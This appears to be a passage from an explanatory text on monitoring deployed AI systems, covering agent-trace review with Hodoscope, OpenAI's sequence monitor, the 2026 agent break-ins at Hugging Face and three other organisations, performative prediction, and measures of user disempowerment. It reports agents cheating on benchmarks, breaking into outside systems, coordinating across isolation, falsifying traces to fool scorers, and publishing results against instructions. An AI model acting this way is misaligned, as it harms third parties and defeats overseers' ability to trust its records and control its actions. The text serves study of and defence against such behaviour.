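Annamalai and colleagues tested URANIA, a system similar to Clio that has this guarantee. With Claude models and ε = 25, only 48% of the cautious attack's answers were right, compared with 100% against Clio. The added randomness can put a disease in a description even if nobody in the cluster mentioned it, so the attacker can't trust the descriptions. However, e^25 is about 72 billion, so the formal guarantee at this setting is almost meaningless. Even this weak protection makes the results substantially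 less useful, for example by reducing the range of topics they cover. The guarantee also applies to each conversation separately, so it may be weaker for someone who has many.

Anthropic plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially, which will hide more of the rare patterns. OpenAI's method uses fixed labels instead of free-text descriptions, and OpenAI publishes only totals covering at least 100 users. Annamalai and colleagues think this method is unlikely to have the kind of open-ended leak they found in Clio, although rare combinations of labels might still expose someone. But if the lender used fixed labels, it might never notice the fake text messages.

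## Finding unusual behaviour in the records of AI agents

Clio sorts conversations by what people asked for, but a company that uses AI agents also needs to know what the agents did. An agent trace is the time-ordered record of an agent's messages, tool calls and their results. Suppose the lender uses an agent to complete loan applications that lack a document. One applicant hasn't sent a payslip, and the agent takes four steps:

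1. It searches for the applicant's payslip and finds none.
2. It opens the file of another applicant, who has the same job at the same company.
3. It enters an annual income of $52,000 in the first applicant's form.
4. It marks the application as complete.

The agent has permission to take each of these steps, and it opens files, enters incomes and completes applications all day. The finished form looks normal too. Only someone who compares step 3 with the two steps before it would notice that the income belongs to another person.

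As with daily drift tests, false alarms add up when a monitor judges many actions separately. If it wrongly flagged one harmless action in 1,000, and its errors were independent, it would flag at least one action in about 39% of harmless traces with 500 actions.

### What a trace contains

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies of agent records published between 2024 and August 2026. Some logging systems record a whole run, while others record only single calls to a model or tool, or only the messages that agents send each other. A record may include inputs and results, times and costs, the agent's written reasoning, and the permissions it had at each step. Some parts follow a fixed format, such as the type of each step and which step started it, while the messages and retrieved documents are free text.

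Software inside the agent's framework can write the trace, or a separate logger can record what passes between the agent and its tools. Even if the lender rents the agent, it could use a separate logger by sending all tool calls through its own server. It would then have a full list of the agent's actions, though perhaps not the agent's reasoning.

Wang and colleagues warn that a detailed log may not provide enough evidence. The lender's trace might record every file the agent opened but not whether the agent had a reason to open it. Two logs in the same format can also mean different things. One system might record "success" whenever a tool returns anything, and another only when the result is usable. The survey includes only papers that describe their methods and tests in detail, and it leaves out most industrial documentation, so it is a better guide to research than to what companies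 do.

### Rules, judges and comparisons

The lender could write a fixed rule that raises an alert whenever the agent opens the file of an applicant it isn't working on. Such a rule takes little compute and gives the same result every time. However, it needs exceptions for cases such as joint applications, and it catches only faults that someone has thought of.

A judge model can read the whole trace and look for named faults, such as "entered information without a source". This covers more cases than a rule, but the judge may miss a fault that nobody has described to it. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix known software bugs. Some agents copied the official fix from the project's version history. When the researchers showed one such action to Claude Opus 4.6, it called the action "a routine investigation step". It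 identified the problem only after they gave it a report describing the trick. The judge saw only a single action, though, so it might have done better with the full trace.

In unsupervised comparison, a tool compares groups of traces, such as those from two models or two sets of tasks, without starting from a list of faults. It shows a person the actions that are much more common in one group, and the person decides whether anything is wrong. This works if faults tend to be concentrated in some groups, for example when a new model has learned a trick that older ones never used.

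### How Hodoscope works

Zhong and colleagues released Hodoscope, a tool for such comparisons, in April 2026. It has five steps:

1. It splits each trace into single actions. A language model summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for the likely reason, and leaves out details of the particular task. Searches for a function in two different programs should therefore get similar summaries.
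2. An encoder turns each summary into an embedding of 3,072 numbers.
3. An algorithm called t-SNE places the actions on a flat map, with similar ones close together. Hodoscope repeats actions from smaller groups so that the largest group doesn't determine the layout.
4. For each group g, Hodoscope estimates how densely its actions fill each point p of the map, written f_g(p), and subtracts the average density of the other groups:

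   Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − average of f(p) over the other groups

5. A person looks at the areas where Δ is high and reads some of the actions there, or works through a ranked list.

If one model's density at some point is 0.30 and the other two models' densities are 0.02 and 0.04, Δ for the first model is 0.30 − 0.03 = 0.27. If all three models do the same thing equally often, Δ is zero, however bad the behaviour is.

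Each action's score is its weight, which increases with Δ, multiplied by its distance from the nearest action already on the ranked list. A distinctive action with a weight of 0.9 and a distance of 0.5 scores 0.45, and an ordinary one with a weight of 0.1 and a distance of 3 scores 0.3. Multiplying by distance keeps the reviewer from reading 50 near-copies of the same action.

### What Hodoscope found

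The researchers tried Hodoscope on three sets of traces with more than 63,000 actions in total. In the first, they compared several models on Commit0, where agents rewrite code removed from a software library. In the second, they compared about 26,000 of GPT-5's actions on ImpossibleBench tasks, which an agent can pass only by cheating, with about 7,000 of its actions on ordinary tasks. In the third, they compared a model called iQuest-Coder with four others on SWE-bench.

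The Commit0 comparison revealed a fault nobody had reported. MiniMax-M2.5 often looked through the project's history, found the original code and copied it. After the maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. Four other models lost about 12.5 percentage points each. All the published scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests the test has 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 solved five fewer tasks and the others solved two fewer each. Ordinary variation between runs could explain some of the smaller losses.

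To measure how much reading the tool saves, Zhong and colleagues recorded the rank to first hit, the position on the list of the first action that is itself misconduct. They averaged it over ten runs, each with a random half of the actions:

| Order of review | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hodoscope without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Hodoscope without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
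| Standard clustering method | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

The clustering method did worse than Hodoscope on all three sets, even though the researchers used the correct answers to choose its settings. Hodoscope is built on comparing groups, but this made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. On the other two sets, a version that favoured actions common within the group did almost as well.

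These ranks probably understate the work a monitoring team would face. Zhong and colleagues measured them within the group they knew to contain the misconduct, whereas a team with ten models would have to read ten lists. They also used fixed rules to decide what counted as a hit, but a tired reviewer might label the same action routine, as the judge model did. Two of the three authors had helped create ImpossibleBench, so they already knew what cheating on it looked like. Even so, the researchers needed less than ten minutes and at most 12 actions for each discovery.

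Hodoscope can also miss faults entirely. Like Clio, it is poor at finding something that happens only once. If every version of the lender's agent copies incomes from other applicants' files, comparing versions won't reveal the fault. The tool also discards the order of actions. A reviewer might therefore see that the agent opens many other applicants' files, but would have to read the full trace to learn that it used them to fill in forms.

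Once a person has identified a fault, a judge model can look for more cases of it. Adding six examples from Hodoscope to the judge's instructions improved GPT-4o-mini's AUROC on ImpossibleBench from 0.619 to 0.684. But the examples reduced the share of cheating traces that a stronger judge, GPT-5.4-mini, caught at a 5% false alarm rate from 86% to 58%, perhaps because it concentrated on the kinds of cheating in the examples.

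### Monitoring the whole sequence as it happens

Hodoscope works on stored traces, whereas the monitor described in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) follows an agent while it works. OpenAI had given some staff access to a model designed to run for very long periods, and the model behaved in ways that tests before this internal release had not revealed. In one case, it was told to post its results only to an internal Slack channel but also published them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen it and used the method in their own work.

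In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. OpenAI notes that each step could look acceptable by itself even though nobody would have approved the result. The company paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can halt a session and ask the user to check it. OpenAI also trained the model to remember its instructions over longer runs.

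Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small number of past cases with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low in severity. That judgement is debatable, because in one of the missed cases the model issued a command that would have stopped every program it had permission to stop, and the command did no harm only because it timed out.

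OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks. It doesn't give the number of cases, the detection rate or the false alarm rate, although it says it has since reduced unnecessary interruptions. It also retrained the model at the same time, so the lack of serious evasion is weak evidence that the monitor works.

### How long it took to notice

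OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026. On the same day, its staff found evidence that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main incidents from that summer with published dates and means of detection are:

| What happened | When | Who noticed | From which record | How long after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents took control of an internal server | 26 June | OpenAI | Security alert about network scanning | 1 day |
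| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, which disclosed it on 16 July | Security logs sorted by a language model | At most 5 days after it began |
| The same break-in, traced to OpenAI's agents | 11–13 July | OpenAI, on 20 July | Alert about unusual account activity, then stolen passwords and keys in stored files | 9 days after it began |
| Claude models broke into three organisations | From April | Anthropic, by 24 July | Stored test transcripts | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest |

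Another case took even longer to reach the authorities. OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, on 18 June. OpenAI knew of this in August and reported it to the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

All the incidents in the table arose in testing, not in customer use. OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could find and exploit software flaws, with its product safeguards switched off. In preliminary experiments after the incident, it found that the agents' tendency to compromise computer systems could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. The incidents are therefore poor evidence of how often customers' agents would behave this way, but they show how long companies can take to notice.

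OpenAI missed some early warning signs and failed to act on others, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, on-call staff traced the network scanning to the test but advised that it did not need to stop. On 5 July, after heavy traffic from the agents made the internal server unavailable, investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, four days before the break-in began.

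The delay for the June incident was only a day if measured to the first alert, but OpenAI took much longer to understand what the alerts meant. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials.

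According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected the attack when a language model sorted its security alerts and several signals together pointed to a break-in. Hugging Face then used other models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. The hosted models it tried first refused to process the attack records, so it ran an open model on its own computers.

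Anthropic began its review because of OpenAI's disclosure. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that the review began on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day, and that Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. Two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026).

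### What the traces showed afterwards

The evidence in Anthropic's case had been in its records for months. According to Fortune (2026), the company reviewed more than 141,000 test runs. Its staff found the incidents within about a day once they knew what to look for.

At OpenAI, the alerts that something was wrong inside the network came from ordinary security and server monitoring. The traces later showed how many agents were involved and how they worked together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. In a random sample of 30 traces, nine agents had received tasks that originated with a single coordinating agent. A monitor that judged each trace separately could have missed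 this coordination, even if it read every trace in full.

No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and OpenAI also found from the traces that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Comparing traces from these tasks with traces from the others would have been much like Hodoscope's comparison on ImpossibleBench, but nobody has shown that it would have revealed the problem in time. OpenAI later reviewed training records and found that cheating had already become more common during training, and that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply.

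Investigators still disagree about what the agents were trying to do. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face, which concluded from about 17,600 recovered actions that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI also says the agents were searching for solutions. METR, which read the agents' reasoning and messages, concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

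METR's team had about 1,300 traces and spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The traces were so long that the team relied heavily on AI agents to read them, which it says were often unreliable. The team used about $400,000 in computing credits, or roughly $300 per trace, though the credits also paid for experiments. Few companies could afford to examine every trace so closely.

Some of the traces were also inaccurate because the agents tried to hide their cheating from the scorer. METR found that about 7% of the traces it evaluated contained small successful falsifications, such as recording a different command from the one that ran. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Both can be true only if those logs are separate from the falsified traces. The lender could reduce the risk of falsified traces by keeping its own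 record of tool calls on a server the agent can't alter.

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions to training and testing. It says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. METR did not check this claim, and OpenAI gives no false alarm rate. A customer could not run the same monitor on a rented agent if the provider hides the agent's reasoning. An earlier alert would have helped only if staff had stopped the test, and on 27 June they decided not to stop it.

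## Measuring a model's effects on people and on its own future data

When an agent breaks into a server, its trace records the break-in. Most models affect the world less directly, through what people do after they see an output. If the lender's model gives someone a high risk score, the lender may charge a higher interest rate, and the higher payments may cause the borrower to default. The log will then contain a high score followed by a default, which looks like a correct prediction.

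*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce predictions that influence the outcomes they forecast. It also mentions traffic predictions, which affect the roads drivers take, and recommendations, which shape what people consume. A performative effect is a change that a model's outputs cause in the world, and so in future data.

### When the data depend on the model

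Ordinary machine learning assumes a fixed distribution of inputs and answers. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with D(θ), the distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the data it produces:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ) over cases Z from D(θ)

Z is an input paired with its correct answer, and ℓ measures the model's error on that pair. The parameters appear twice because a new model changes both the predictions and the data. The lender usually can't compute this risk before deployment because it doesn't know how borrowers will respond.

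A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data it produces. Retraining on those data returns the same model. Suppose that 12% of one group of borrowers would default at the lender's standard interest rate. The lender charges more when the model predicts more risk, and each extra point of predicted risk adds 0.4 points to the true default rate:

actual default rate = 12% + 0.4 × predicted default rate

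The first model, trained on loans at the standard rate, predicts that 12% of the group will default. The lender sets its prices accordingly, and 16.8% default. The retrained model predicts 16.8%, and 18.7% default. After a few more rounds, the predicted and actual default rates both settle at 20%.

During the first rounds, a monitor that compared predictions with defaults might raise alerts, and staff would probably blame the economy and retrain the model. Once the default rate settles at 20%, the predictions match the outcomes and each month resembles the last, so a drift detector raises no alerts. Yet the lender's own pricing causes 8 of those 20 percentage points. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) notes that a stable model "appears optimal on the distribution it gives rise to". If the lender takes its reference window from this period, it will treat the extra defaults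 as normal.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable point if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. If each point of predicted risk added 1.1 points to the default rate instead of 0.4, each retraining would raise the prediction until it reached 100%.

A stable model may not have the lowest performative risk. If the lender measures squared error, counting a default as 1 and a repayment as 0, the stable model has an average loss of 0.16. A model that predicted no defaults would underestimate the risk, but its average loss would be only 0.12. The lender would charge everyone the standard rate, so fewer people would default and the outcomes would be easier to predict.

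In this case the lower loss also benefits borrowers, but that is not always so. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. In one version, the coin would land heads 70% of the time without the model's influence. The stable model predicts 77%, which is correct once the model is in use. The model with the lowest performative risk predicts 90% and raises the true rate to 80%. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025) points out that such effects compound when a company deploys several models over time.

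### Police patrols that confirm their own records

The loop is harder to escape when predictions also determine where new data is collected. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) model a police force with one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each in B. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and visits the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, the urn gains another ball of that colour.

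Suppose both areas have the same crime rate, but the old records list 60 crimes in A and 40 in B, perhaps because patrols used to favour A. The officer visits A on about 60% of days and finds crime equally often in both places, so about 60% of the new records also come from A. The long-run share of visits to A follows a beta distribution with parameters 60 and 40, with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of about 5 points. More data never corrects the imbalance. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run share between 0% and 100% is equally likely.

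Once the share settles, the records match the patrols, and each month's records resemble the previous month's. The population stability index would therefore be close to zero, even though the records are wrong about where crime happens.

Ensign and colleagues also consider unequal crime rates. If an officer finds crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, the model eventually sends every patrol to B, but this can take a very long time. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour and we ignore chance, B's share of visits reaches 60% only after about 1,400 more recorded crimes, which would take roughly 37 years at one visit a day. For differences this small, old records and early luck would matter more in practice than the runaway effect.

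Crimes that residents report can weaken the loop because they don't depend on where the officer goes. In the same example, A has about 48% of the crime. If reported crimes and the officer's discoveries have equal weight in the data, the paper's formula gives A about 46% of the visits in the long run. If reports have a tenth of the weight, A gets about 38%. These figures assume that residents of both areas report crime equally reliably.

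The urn is a simplified model, not a study of a real police force. Ensign and colleagues cite a simulation by Lum and Isaac that is somewhat closer to practice. Lum and Isaac applied the algorithm of PredPol, a commercial policing product, to drug crime in Oakland, and found that it would have repeatedly sent police to the same neighbourhoods. But they estimated where drug users lived from a synthetic population, and no officer followed the predictions.

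The urn's data also depend on its history, whereas in the original framework the same model always produces the same data. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) uses a version in which the predictions and the current data together determine the next data. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies stable points when outcomes are visible for only some cases, as when a lender sees repayment only on the loans it approved.

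### The comparison missing from the log

After the lender's predictions settle, its log shows a group whose predicted and actual default rates are both 20%. The log could look the same whether the interest rate affects how often these borrowers default or they would default 20% of the time at any interest rate. To distinguish these cases, the lender has to know what the borrowers would have done at a different interest rate, but each of them received only one.

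Comparing defaults before and after the model's launch is unreliable, because unemployment may have risen in the same months. Comparing borrowers with high and low scores is worse, since the model gives high scores to people who were probably riskier to begin with.

A randomised holdout provides a fair comparison. The lender randomly chooses some borrowers and charges them the standard rate whatever their score. If 12% of them default and 20% of the others do, the pricing probably caused the difference. With about 330 borrowers in each group, the lender would have an 80% chance of detecting this 8-point effect. Detecting a 2-point effect, from 18% to 20%, with the same probability would take about 6,000 in each group.

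Online platforms can run much larger experiments. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes one from spring 2022. A video platform randomly assigned 10% of its registered users to a treatment group and 90% to a control group. For eight days, the platform could boost short reminder videos from celebrities late at night for the treatment group. After checking that the two groups had been similar before the experiment, the researchers compared 100,000 active users from each.

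In a staggered release, the lender introduces the model at one branch after another in random order and uses the branches still waiting as the comparison. This suits a company that doesn't want to exclude anyone permanently. But once every branch has the model, no branches are left to compare against, so the lender can't use this method to measure effects that take longer to appear than the release lasts.

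Both designs can fail when people affect one another. If a navigation app sends most drivers down a side street, drivers in the holdout also face the extra traffic there, so comparing the two groups would understate the app's effect on the city. The lender could compare whole towns instead, but it would have far fewer units.

Experiments on people also raise questions of consent. *Outer Limits* (2026) describes a Facebook study that altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users, and an unauthorised experiment that placed undisclosed AI-generated comments in the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. The forum's moderators reported that nobody had consulted the community first.

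Data from outside the system can fill in outcomes missing from the log. The lender could use credit-bureau records to see whether applicants it refused repaid loans elsewhere, just as crime reports provide some information about areas without patrols. The lender would still need a comparison group to find out what its model caused.

### Performative power and online search

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of how much a company can change people's behaviour through its algorithm:

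P = largest value, over possible actions f, of the average over users u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is what user u does now, z_f(u) is what the same user would do if the company took action f, dist is the size of the difference, and E is an average over chance. Suppose a new recommendation algorithm would make one viewer watch 30 minutes more and another 10 minutes less, and would not affect a third. The average size of the change is about 13 minutes, because increases and decreases don't cancel out. Performative power is the largest average that any available action could produce, so a careful experiment with one action gives a lower bound.

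Hardt and colleagues also separate learning from steering. If φ is the current model and θ a new one, and R(φ, θ) is the new model's loss on the data the current model produces, then

PR(θ) = R(φ, θ) + [R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ)]

The first term measures how well the new model fits existing data, and the bracket measures how much deploying it changes the loss by changing people's behaviour. In the lending example, a model that predicts no defaults has a loss of 0.20 on current data, where 20% of borrowers default. Deploying it would reduce the loss by 0.08, to 0.12. A lender that tested the model only on stored records would reject it. If a company has little performative power, the bracket is close to zero, and the company can do hardly any better than learn from existing data. In the paper's theoretical model of a market, a monopoly maximises this power and competition reduces it.

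*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) estimated the effect of search rankings on clicks without the search companies' help. The researchers built a browser extension called Powermeter, which 85 people used in everyday searches between September 2023 and January 2024. When a participant searched on Google or Bing, the extension briefly hid the page and randomly chose to leave it unchanged, swap two results, or hide ads or shopping boxes. It recorded which result the participant clicked but not the search terms. The researchers discarded clicks from each person's first four days, in case people behaved differently at the start, and clicks from pages the extension could not reliably alter. That left 45,625 clicks, almost 99% of them on Google.

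Moving Google's first result down one place reduced its share of clicks from 43% to 24%, a 44% loss of traffic. Moving it down two places reduced its traffic by more than half. On searches that normally show a shopping box, moving the result down one place and showing ads and boxes reduced its traffic by 66% compared with its original position without them. The 66% figure is less certain because these searches made up only 3.2% of the data, about 1,500 clicks across all the arrangements.

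Whichever result the extension placed first received the most clicks on average. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues concluded that every ranking they tested was performatively stable, at least compared with other simple reorderings. A search company that judged its rankings only by which result people clicked most could therefore find evidence for any of them. The random swaps also showed that Google's order contained information about quality, since its original first result attracted more clicks when placed first than the other results did.

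The researchers recruited participants personally or by email, so the exact percentages may not apply to all users, but the European Commission had reported a similar effect in the UK for a move of two places. The experiment measured immediate clicks. Researchers would have to follow people for much longer to show whether rankings changed what they bought or believed.

### Better scores from more predictable people

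A recommender can improve its accuracy by predicting people better or by making them easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) uses the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a shift caused by an algorithm's own predictions or behaviour. Suppose a recommender correctly predicts 60% of clicks by people with varied interests and 90% of clicks by people with one main interest. If the two groups are equally active, its accuracy is 75%. If its recommendations narrow people's interests until 80% of clicks come from the second group, its accuracy rises to 84%. A quality monitor would record this as an improvement, although the recommender predicts neither group better.

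The paper calls an incentive "hidden" if the learning system behaves as though it did not exist. For example, a system that optimises only its next prediction may ignore how that prediction changes the user. A change in the training method could reveal the incentive, and the system might then start to influence its users in ways the designers didn't intend. Designers therefore need to consider both the system's accuracy and what it gains from changing people.

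### Emotional reliance on ChatGPT

A chatbot's most important effects may be on users' beliefs and relationships, which are harder to measure than clicks. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) counts signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships, well-being or obligations as concerning emotional reliance. It estimates from real use that about 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, 0.15% of users would be about 1.2 million people.

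Because such cases are rare, even a low false-positive rate can greatly inflate the estimate. If the true rate were 0.05%, a classifier that found every case but wrongly flagged one user in 1,000 would give an estimate of 0.15%. OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to find enough of the true cases, and that its estimates may change materially as its definitions and methods develop.

OpenAI also estimated that an update to GPT-5 reduced undesirable responses in this area by about 80% in recent traffic, compared with the August version. In a separate evaluation on difficult conversations, clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable responses from the updated model than from GPT-4o. Both figures measure the model's responses, not whether users became less dependent on it.

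### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied a wider set of effects in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. Relying on an AI for a skill or deferring to it doesn't count by itself.

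Because a transcript rarely shows a person's values, the researchers mainly measured disempowerment *potential*. For example, a conversation has severe potential for reality distortion if Claude confirms a delusion. One Claude model removed clearly irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The researchers then used Clio, Anthropic's clustering system, to describe common patterns. In one, users repeatedly asked for complete romantic messages and appeared to send them word for word.

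| Measure | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for reality distortion | 0.076% |
| Signs of severe user vulnerability | About 0.3% |
| Signs that a user adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user took an action that conflicted with their values | 0.018% |

Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. The overall rate could therefore fall just because more programmers started using Claude.

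More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a weak guarantee on a four-level scale, since "moderate" and "severe" are one level apart. The first filter also missed slightly more than 10% of the conversations with moderate or severe signs.

Sharma and colleagues think the rates of actual disempowerment are probably a lower bound, because many people never return to tell Claude that they regret something. But false alarms inflate the measured rates. If the process wrongly flagged one conversation in 5,000 as showing a distorted belief, about two-fifths of the reported cases would be mistakes.

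### What a conversation omits about someone's life

Suppose a user asks a model for a breakup message and replies, "Perfect, I'll send it." The transcript doesn't show whether the user sent it, whether the relationship would have ended anyway, or whether the user had already discussed the decision with friends for months. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow the same person over time.

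Trends are also hard to interpret. The researchers found that moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common across more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The timing roughly matched the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but the rise continued gradually over several months. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or the people who left ratings may have changed. A change in topics could not explain the whole increase, since rates also rose within the highest-risk topics.

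Users rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more favourably than average. This is consistent with the reaction to GPT-4o's sycophantic update, and it suggests a possible loop in which ratings train a model to give disempowering answers, which users then rate highly. Sharma and colleagues tested part of this loop on 360 artificial prompts, using a preference model, which scores answers during training. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not substantially change how often responses were disempowering. This gives little support for a strong loop, but the preference model also did not reliably discourage such responses.

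Surveys can measure effects outside the conversation. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* describes research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that combined survey responses from more than 4,000 users with a month-long study of 981 people. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that heavy use caused the problems, since people who were already lonely or distressed may have turned to ChatGPT more often.

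### Using these rates as early warnings

The measures can still be useful before anyone has established harm. Outcomes such as a lost friendship may take months to appear, and the company may never learn of them, but a classifier can process last week's conversations today. Sharma and colleagues also found that signs of actual disempowerment were more common when users showed more dependence, attachment or vulnerability, or treated Claude as an authority. Those signs came from the same transcripts, so the link is not independent evidence of harm, but it gives a company a reason to look more closely when the rates rise.

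A company can learn more from such a measure by including it in A/B tests of new versions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of severe reality-distortion potential from 0.076%, it would need about 31,000 independent conversations with each version. To have the same chance of detecting a rise of one-fifth, it would need about 570,000 with each version. The company could also survey a random sample of users from both groups about their relationships and well-being to find out whether the difference extends beyond the chat.

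A company that changes its definitions or its classifier needs to run the old and new ones side by side for a while, as with canary prompts. It should also save the weekly totals from random samples of ordinary traffic. Anthropic keeps standard conversations for only a limited period, so Sharma and colleagues had to use rated conversations, which are less representative, to study the historical trend.

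## Turning alerts into incidents, reports and rollbacks

Suppose the lender has a separate monitor for its partner's app, and the monitor raises an alert because eight applicants in a row fall into the lowest income band. Someone has to find out why, decide what to do with those applications, and perhaps tell a regulator.

One participant in a NIST workshop said there was no clear plan for this stage. A single remark doesn't show how common the problem is, but Rao and colleagues present it as part of a wider lack of guidance on reporting and responding to incidents. Another participant did not know where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

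### From an alert to a case

One fault can set off many alerts. The app's monthly incomes would trigger the app's own monitor and the range check on every application with an annual income below $15,000, and a refused customer might complain. If the lender's software groups alerts that share a source, a field and a starting time, staff get one case to investigate instead of dozens. But grouping can also hide a problem. The complaints about Claude in August 2025 came from three overlapping bugs, and anyone who treated them as one case might have stopped looking after finding the first.

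Triage is a quick assessment before anyone knows the cause. Staff check whether the monitor is working, whether the problem is continuing, how many people it affects and whether the lender can undo the harm. Severity should depend on these answers, not on the size of the test statistic, because a trivial change can produce a large one. The lender might require action within an hour if wrong decisions are still reaching customers, and within a week if they aren't.

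Each case also needs an owner with the authority to act. Before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff investigated a warning and let the test continue. The lender should decide in advance who can stop the model and what evidence that person needs to do so.

### Setting a threshold from costs and capacity

Suppose the lender's agent completes 2,000 applications a day, and 10 of them contain a serious fault, such as an income copied from another applicant's file. A judge model gives each trace a suspicion score, and staff read the traces that score above a threshold. Reading a trace takes half an hour and costs $30, while a missed fault costs the lender $1,000 on average.

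| Threshold | Alerts a day | Faults caught | Faults missed | Cost of reading | Cost of misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 200 | 9 | 1 | $6,000 | $1,000 | $7,000 |
| Medium | 60 | 8 | 2 | $1,800 | $2,000 | $3,800 |
| High | 15 | 5 | 5 | $450 | $5,000 | $5,450 |

The medium threshold is the cheapest. In general, a trace is worth reading if

p × M > R

where p is the probability that it contains a fault, M is the cost of a missed fault and R is the cost of reading the trace. Here the break-even probability is 30 / 1,000, or 3%. Moving from the high threshold to the medium one adds 45 alerts with three faults among them, or 6.7%, so they are worth reading. Moving to the low threshold adds 140 more alerts but only one more fault, or 0.7%.

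Reading 60 traces takes 30 hours, about a day's work for four people. If the lender has only two reviewers, they can read 30. If they choose those 30 at random from the 60 alerts, they will catch about four faults and the total cost will be $6,900, which is worse than using the high threshold. If they start with the highest scores, they will catch about six and the total will be $4,900, assuming the faults are evenly spread among the lower-scoring alerts. Two more reviewers would save the lender about $1,100 a day, even after paying them.

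The lender can't tell from the alerts how many faults the monitor misses, so it also has to read a random sample of unflagged traces. At the medium threshold, 2 of the 1,940 unflagged traces contain a fault. A daily sample of 100 would include a faulty trace about once every ten days, so a useful estimate would take months.

The calculation also counts only the lender's costs. An applicant who is wrongly refused might lose a home while the lender loses very little, and a threshold that minimises the lender's costs would then be too high.

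People who see mostly false alarms tend to dismiss alerts without examining them properly, which is known as alert fatigue. With the low threshold, 191 of the 200 daily alerts are false. If tired reviewers overlook a third of the nine real faults, they will catch six, fewer than with the medium threshold and full attention. Wong and colleagues raised this concern about the Epic sepsis model, since only about one in eight of the hospital stays it flagged involved sepsis.

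### Restrict, roll back or retrain

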